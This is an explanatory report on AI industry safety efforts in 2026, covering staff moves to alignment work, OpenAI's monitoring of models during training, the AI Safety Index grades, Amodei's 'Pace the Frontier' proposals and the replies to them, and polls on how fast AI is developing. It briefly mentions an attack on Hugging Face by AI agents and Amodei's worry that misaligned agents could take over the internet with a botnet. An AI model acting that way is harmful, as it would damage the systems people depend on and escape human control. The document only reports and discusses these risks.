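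Anthropic has moved more than 100 technical employees from the teams that work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and running the models to projects such as alignment, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. This is better evidence than a hiring announcement because each move also reduces the number of people working on capability. But the number means little without the size of the technical staff. A hundred people would be 10% of a staff of 1,000 and 2.5% of a staff of 4,000.

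The other fragment concerns computing power. OpenAI now monitors its most capable models during training and tests that involve tools, and it estimates that this monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. That is much less than 20% of everything the company uses. If a company used 30 of its 100 units of computing power to run monitored models, for example, monitoring would add about six. The figure also excludes all other safety work, so it doesn't measure OpenAI's total safety effort.

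### A C+ at best

The best-known attempt to compare companies' safety efforts is the AI Safety Index, which the Future of Life Institute publishes twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for keeping very advanced AI under control), governance, and information sharing. The experts used public documents and companies' answers to a voluntary questionnaire.

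| Company | Overall grade | Score | Grade in winter 2025 | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Not graded | F |

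Of the eight companies with an earlier grade, four received a lower one this time and only Meta received a higher one. Small changes in a letter grade mean little, however. A C+ starts at 2.3, and OpenAI missed it by 0.02. If all seven reviewers graded all six areas and the areas counted equally, one reviewer grading OpenAI a full letter higher in one area would have raised its score by about 0.024, enough to keep its C+. The gap between Anthropic's 2.66 and xAI's 0.65 is far too large to explain this way.

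The seven reviewers could weight the indicators as they chose. The institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much they disagreed. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, which helps companies that publish a lot. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores don't certify how safely any particular model performs. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before the attack on Hugging Face and all the pauses in the earlier table.

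The publisher has strong opinions about AI. It published the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments, and its page *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* lists the multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation that it launched in early 2026. Several reviewers also campaign on AI risk, including Stuart Russell, who thinks companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so".

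A panel with these views might grade the whole industry harshly, but that wouldn't explain why it put some companies far above others. The existential safety grades are easier to dispute. The panel failed Mistral partly because the company's leaders play down the danger from frontier AI. Someone who agrees with LeCun that catastrophe is very unlikely would say that Mistral lost marks for disagreeing with the panel. The same person would find it harder to dismiss the complaint that some companies have published no safety framework.

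### What insiders ask for

Some employees of frontier AI companies want the industry to slow down, and they made their case in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The letter can't show what share of their colleagues agree, because those who didn't sign may have disagreed or may have feared for their jobs.

In September, Amodei linked to the letter when he published his own essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its successors. According to UNN, a METR study found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. The second reason is the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents more capable than the ones in that attack, but no better aligned, could take over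 the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers).

He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about deception or loss of control from the weak models of that time. He compares studying those models to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, so he believes even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

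Amodei proposes three steps. Each company would first give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. The evaluators would do the job of the inspectors in the example of the two racing companies, though nobody would yet impose a penalty. Anthropic committed to the first step, and METR began its evaluation in October.

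The news agency ANI reported that month that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), however, Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model on its own. All three men therefore accept that a company should sometimes wait, but they differ over whether companies need to do it together.

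"Pacing" is also much milder than what many people want. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might develop powerful AI first. Instead, he wants laws that require risk assessments, outside audits and embedded evaluators, and that limit how fast AI can improve itself. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. If the talks failed, he would resume as slowly as he could without losing to China.

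Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Amodei's essay does defend Anthropic's strategy of staying near the front and setting an example, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies soon become interested in the practice too. The AI Safety Index offers some support for this, since five of the leading companies have now published fuller safety frameworks. But four of those five also weakened their pledges to pause, so bad practices may spread between rivals as easily as good ones.

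People inside AI companies can't speak for the public. Amodei's company, Anthropic, might benefit from a slower race that preserved its position, and he argues that developers can coordinate without losing their commercial advantage. His proposal is more credible where Anthropic would have to give something up, such as by letting outsiders watch how it trains its models.

### What the polls asked

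In September 2026, the Associated Press-NORC Center, an American polling organisation, asked US adults about the pace of AI development. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% chose "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". The centre's own summary, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), adds that eight in ten want the government to prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control.

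About half of the respondents thought it extremely or very important for the government to promote innovation, and slightly fewer said the same about competing with China. President Trump's policy of AI "dominance" nearly reverses these priorities. This may be the clearest sign that the course Washington encourages the industry to take differs from what Americans want. But the pollsters asked how important each goal was, so a respondent could call all of them very important without deciding which should come first.

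Politico commissioned a broader poll from the research company Public First, which questioned more than 2,000 adults in each of six countries on 13–15 September. Respondents chose between pausing development to reduce the risks, because AI is already good enough, and continuing it, because more powerful models would bring significant benefits. The Ukrainian site Irtafax reports that 45.1–50.8% of respondents in each country preferred a pause, while 30.6–39.8% preferred to continue.

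Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, a Romanian report on the poll, describes the results as a majority for a pause. Support for a pause was highest in Britain, at 51%, and lowest in Germany, at 45%. The margin of error was 2.2 points, so even the British result doesn't establish a majority. The poll does show that in every country more people wanted a pause than wanted to continue.

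Politico's question combined two opinions, that AI is good enough and that development should pause. It had no option for people who think chatbots are still useless but want a pause anyway, or for people who, like Amodei, want development to continue more slowly. That may be one reason the American figure for a pause is at least 13 points below the 64% who told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. Amodei's position fits the AP-NORC majority's view quite well but conflicts with the option that about half of Politico's respondents chose.

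In the same poll, between 55% and 65% of people in each country saw at least a "moderate" risk that AI would destroy humanity. Across the six countries, 12% thought it almost certain. "Moderate" isn't a numerical probability, so these answers can't be compared with the 10% median from AI Impacts. Politics made some difference in the United States, where Trump's 2024 voters split 44% to 40% in favour of a pause. Nearly half of them thought the country shouldn't fall behind others on AI, even if keeping its lead meant taking risks.

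The poll's timing probably raised the figures. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with his warning about human extinction on 8 September, and Amodei's first essay appeared on 12 September, the day before the Politico poll began. Someone who had just heard AI researchers warn of human extinction might well choose a pause, then feel less worried a few months later. Only asking the same questions again could show whether support for a pause is lasting or growing.

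All six countries are also rich and Western. A Gallup poll of 37 countries had more positive results. In 34 of them, more adults expressed positive feelings about AI than negative ones (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). Gallup asked about feelings, so respondents could like AI and still want it to develop more slowly.

### Using AI while wanting it slower

OpenAI has about 1.2 billion weekly users, or roughly one person in seven. At first sight, this is hard to reconcile with the polls in which people say AI is developing too fast.

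Some of the difference could arise because some people use AI and others worry about it, but the two groups must overlap in any country where they add up to more than 100% of adults. For example, if 60% of adults use AI and 64% think it is developing too fast, at least 24% must be in both groups.

Their position can be consistent. A teacher who uses a chatbot to plan lessons is choosing a product that already exists, while the pollsters asked about more powerful ones to come. She may be satisfied with what she has, as Politico's "good enough" option described. If she gave up her chatbot in protest, OpenAI would lose one of its 1.2 billion users and continue its research at the same speed, and she would spend more time preparing lessons. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, told the Associated Press that he feared losing his job to self-driving trucks. Refusing to use a chatbot would not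 make his job any safer.

People who trust users' choices can fairly infer that many of those 1.2 billion find today's products worth their time. A government that switched off existing chatbots would take away something people want, and perhaps few of those who chose a pause meant that. But "weekly user" is a loose measure, since someone who asks for one recipe counts the same as someone who works with the chatbot all day.

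They can also point out that Politico's question mentioned significant benefits but didn't describe a particular loss for respondents to weigh. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI does speed up medicine, a slowdown will have victims like him, and respondents might choose differently if the question described them.

Critics of the industry can fairly infer that heavy use of AI doesn't amount to consent to the race. The AP-NORC result is strong evidence that most Americans would prefer a slower pace, and concern about the pace crosses party lines. But critics can't infer that people want any particular slowdown. Someone who said "too fast" might want a delay of six weeks or ten years, and might not want it if China carried on. A pollster could find out by asking about a specific policy, such as a two-year halt to training more powerful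 models that applied only to American companies, and then about the same halt with China included.
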